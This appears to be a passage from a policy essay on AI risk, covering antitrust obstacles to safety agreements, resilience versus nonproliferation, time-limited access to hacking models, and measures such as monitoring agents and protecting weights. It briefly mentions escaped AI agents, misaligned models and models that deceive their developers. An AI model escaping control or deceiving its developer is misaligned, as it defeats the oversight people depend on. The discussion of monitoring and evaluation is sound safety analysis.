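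Good intentions would probably not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agreed to limit competition for the sake of safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The engineers argued that competitive bidding would encourage cheap and dangerous work. The court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and an industry couldn't overrule that decision.

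This rule makes sense because cartels have an incentive to present themselves as safety measures, and judges can't easily tell which ones are. But it also means the law treats competition as the public's protection even where competition is the source of the danger. The simplest solution is for a government to set the limit, because a company that waits 60 days to comply with the law hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals. A narrow exemption for talks about safety could also work, if officials attended the talks and published the results.

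A limit's design matters as much as its legality. If a limit restrains only the leading company, rivals will catch up, and in the race model a smaller lead means fewer precautions. With an enmity of 0.5, halving a lead of 0.1 raises the risk of disaster from 80% to 90%. A waiting period that applies to every developer avoids this, at least within one country. It doesn't bind foreign rivals, so people who think China is close behind and dangerous will reject limits that others find obviously sensible.

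### Making attacks matter less

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish two approaches to catastrophic misuse. Nonproliferation means trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Resilience means assuming that many people will have it and making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from the harm they do. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, because the knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and keeps getting cheaper to use. They also think nonproliferation makes society more fragile, since a few companies holding all the powerful models become single points of failure.

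They also argue that the model is often the wrong place to stop an attack. A marketing department and a fraudster might ask for a persuasive email in the same words. But an email provider can see that the same message has gone to 50,000 strangers with a link to a fake bank page. It can block the fraud without knowing which AI system wrote the message, or whether any did.

The great advantage of this approach is that no one has to identify bad actors in advance. A hospital with tested backups can recover from a criminal's attack, an escaped AI agent or a faulty software update. Factories that can quickly make vaccines would help against a terrorist's virus, a laboratory accident or a new disease that arises naturally.

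Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and resilience takes time to build. If a new model can find security flaws faster than hospitals can fix them, hospitals will be vulnerable even if they know how to defend themselves. Resilience is also a weak answer to Bostrom's most extreme cases, because some weapons might do so much damage the first time they are used that no one could recover. Resilience measures such as backups also don't help people whose work and votes no longer matter.

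A temporary restriction can give defenders some of the missing time. If organisations repair half of their remaining flaws each month, a three-month head start cuts the number of flaws to an eighth before attackers get the same tool. Most of that reduction comes in the first two months. If nobody repairs anything, the restriction only delays attacks. So vetted access to a hacking model makes most sense when it has an end date and comes with money for the organisations that are slowest to update, such as small hospitals and town councils. An end date also gives the trusted group less time to turn its head start into lasting power.

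The good actor versus bad actor framing seems to lead to good policy on who should get a dangerous tool first, while others prepare. It is a poor basis for deciding who should have such tools permanently, because intentions change and even trusted organisations fail.

### What both sides can support

Some measures are useful whichever source of harm turns out to be larger. Repairing software flaws and keeping backups are the clearest examples. Incident reports help police learn about new methods of attack and help engineers learn about new ways for systems to fail. Monitoring AI agents can expose a criminal customer or a misaligned model.

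Protecting model weights from theft also belongs on the list. It keeps models out of criminals' hands and makes slowing down less risky, because a company that pauses doesn't have to fear that a rival will steal its work and carry on. A company can keep its weights secure and still let inspectors test the model thoroughly.

Independent evaluation is slightly harder to justify to someone who worries only about malicious outsiders, who may see evaluators as extra people who could leak secrets. But companies need outside evaluators to test their safeguards against misuse anyway, and the same people can look for signs that a model deceives its developer. This adds fairly little to the cost of hiring them.

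People are least likely to agree on permanent restrictions and on the pace of development. Someone who fears terrorists more than companies may want the best models kept closed forever, which someone who fears concentrated power may see as the worst possible outcome. Slowing down gives defenders more time against criminals too, so even someone who thinks only about malice has a reason to want it. The disagreement about pace is mostly over whether a foreign rival would use the time better.

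### Are structural remedies too slow and vague?

A practical official might accept everything critics say about competition and still prefer to concentrate on malicious people. A developer can block a customer right away, but "change the incentives" isn't an instruction anybody can carry out, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether they did. Shah and colleagues also remark that each structural risk often needs its own solution, which makes the job look endless.

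The record in Congress supports this complaint. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Even if SAFE passed tomorrow, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Models can become outdated in that time. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, the novices in the biology trial had barely started work with models that now look old.

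Acting quickly has drawbacks, however. The June directive took effect in one evening, but it was as vague as people accuse structural remedies of being. Anthropic didn't know in detail what it had done wrong, and other developers didn't know whether they would be next. The government withdrew the order within three weeks, leaving no public standard for judging the next model.

Structural rules can be quite precise. "Report a loss of control within 72 hours" and "wait 60 days before using a new model for AI research" are both clearer than "keep dangerous models from untrustworthy people". Some structural rules can also take effect quickly. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. The auditors may not be good, though, since a company with four weeks to find one may well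 choose the least demanding.

The Montreal Protocol shows that even countries can act quickly. They signed it in September 1987, a little over two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer. But conditions were good, since only a few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and inspectors could identify a banned gas. AI also has few leading producers, but it has no obvious substitute, and there is no agreement yet on what inspectors should measure.

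The complaint is mostly fair for remedies against gradual disempowerment. Proposals to preserve people's influence over the economy seldom specify who should do what by when, so governments usually have nothing specific to enforce. Until they do, it makes sense to devote most of the effort to rules for developers and stronger defences, and a smaller amount to measuring how much people's influence is changing. Such measurement is cheap, and the starting point would be very hard to reconstruct later.
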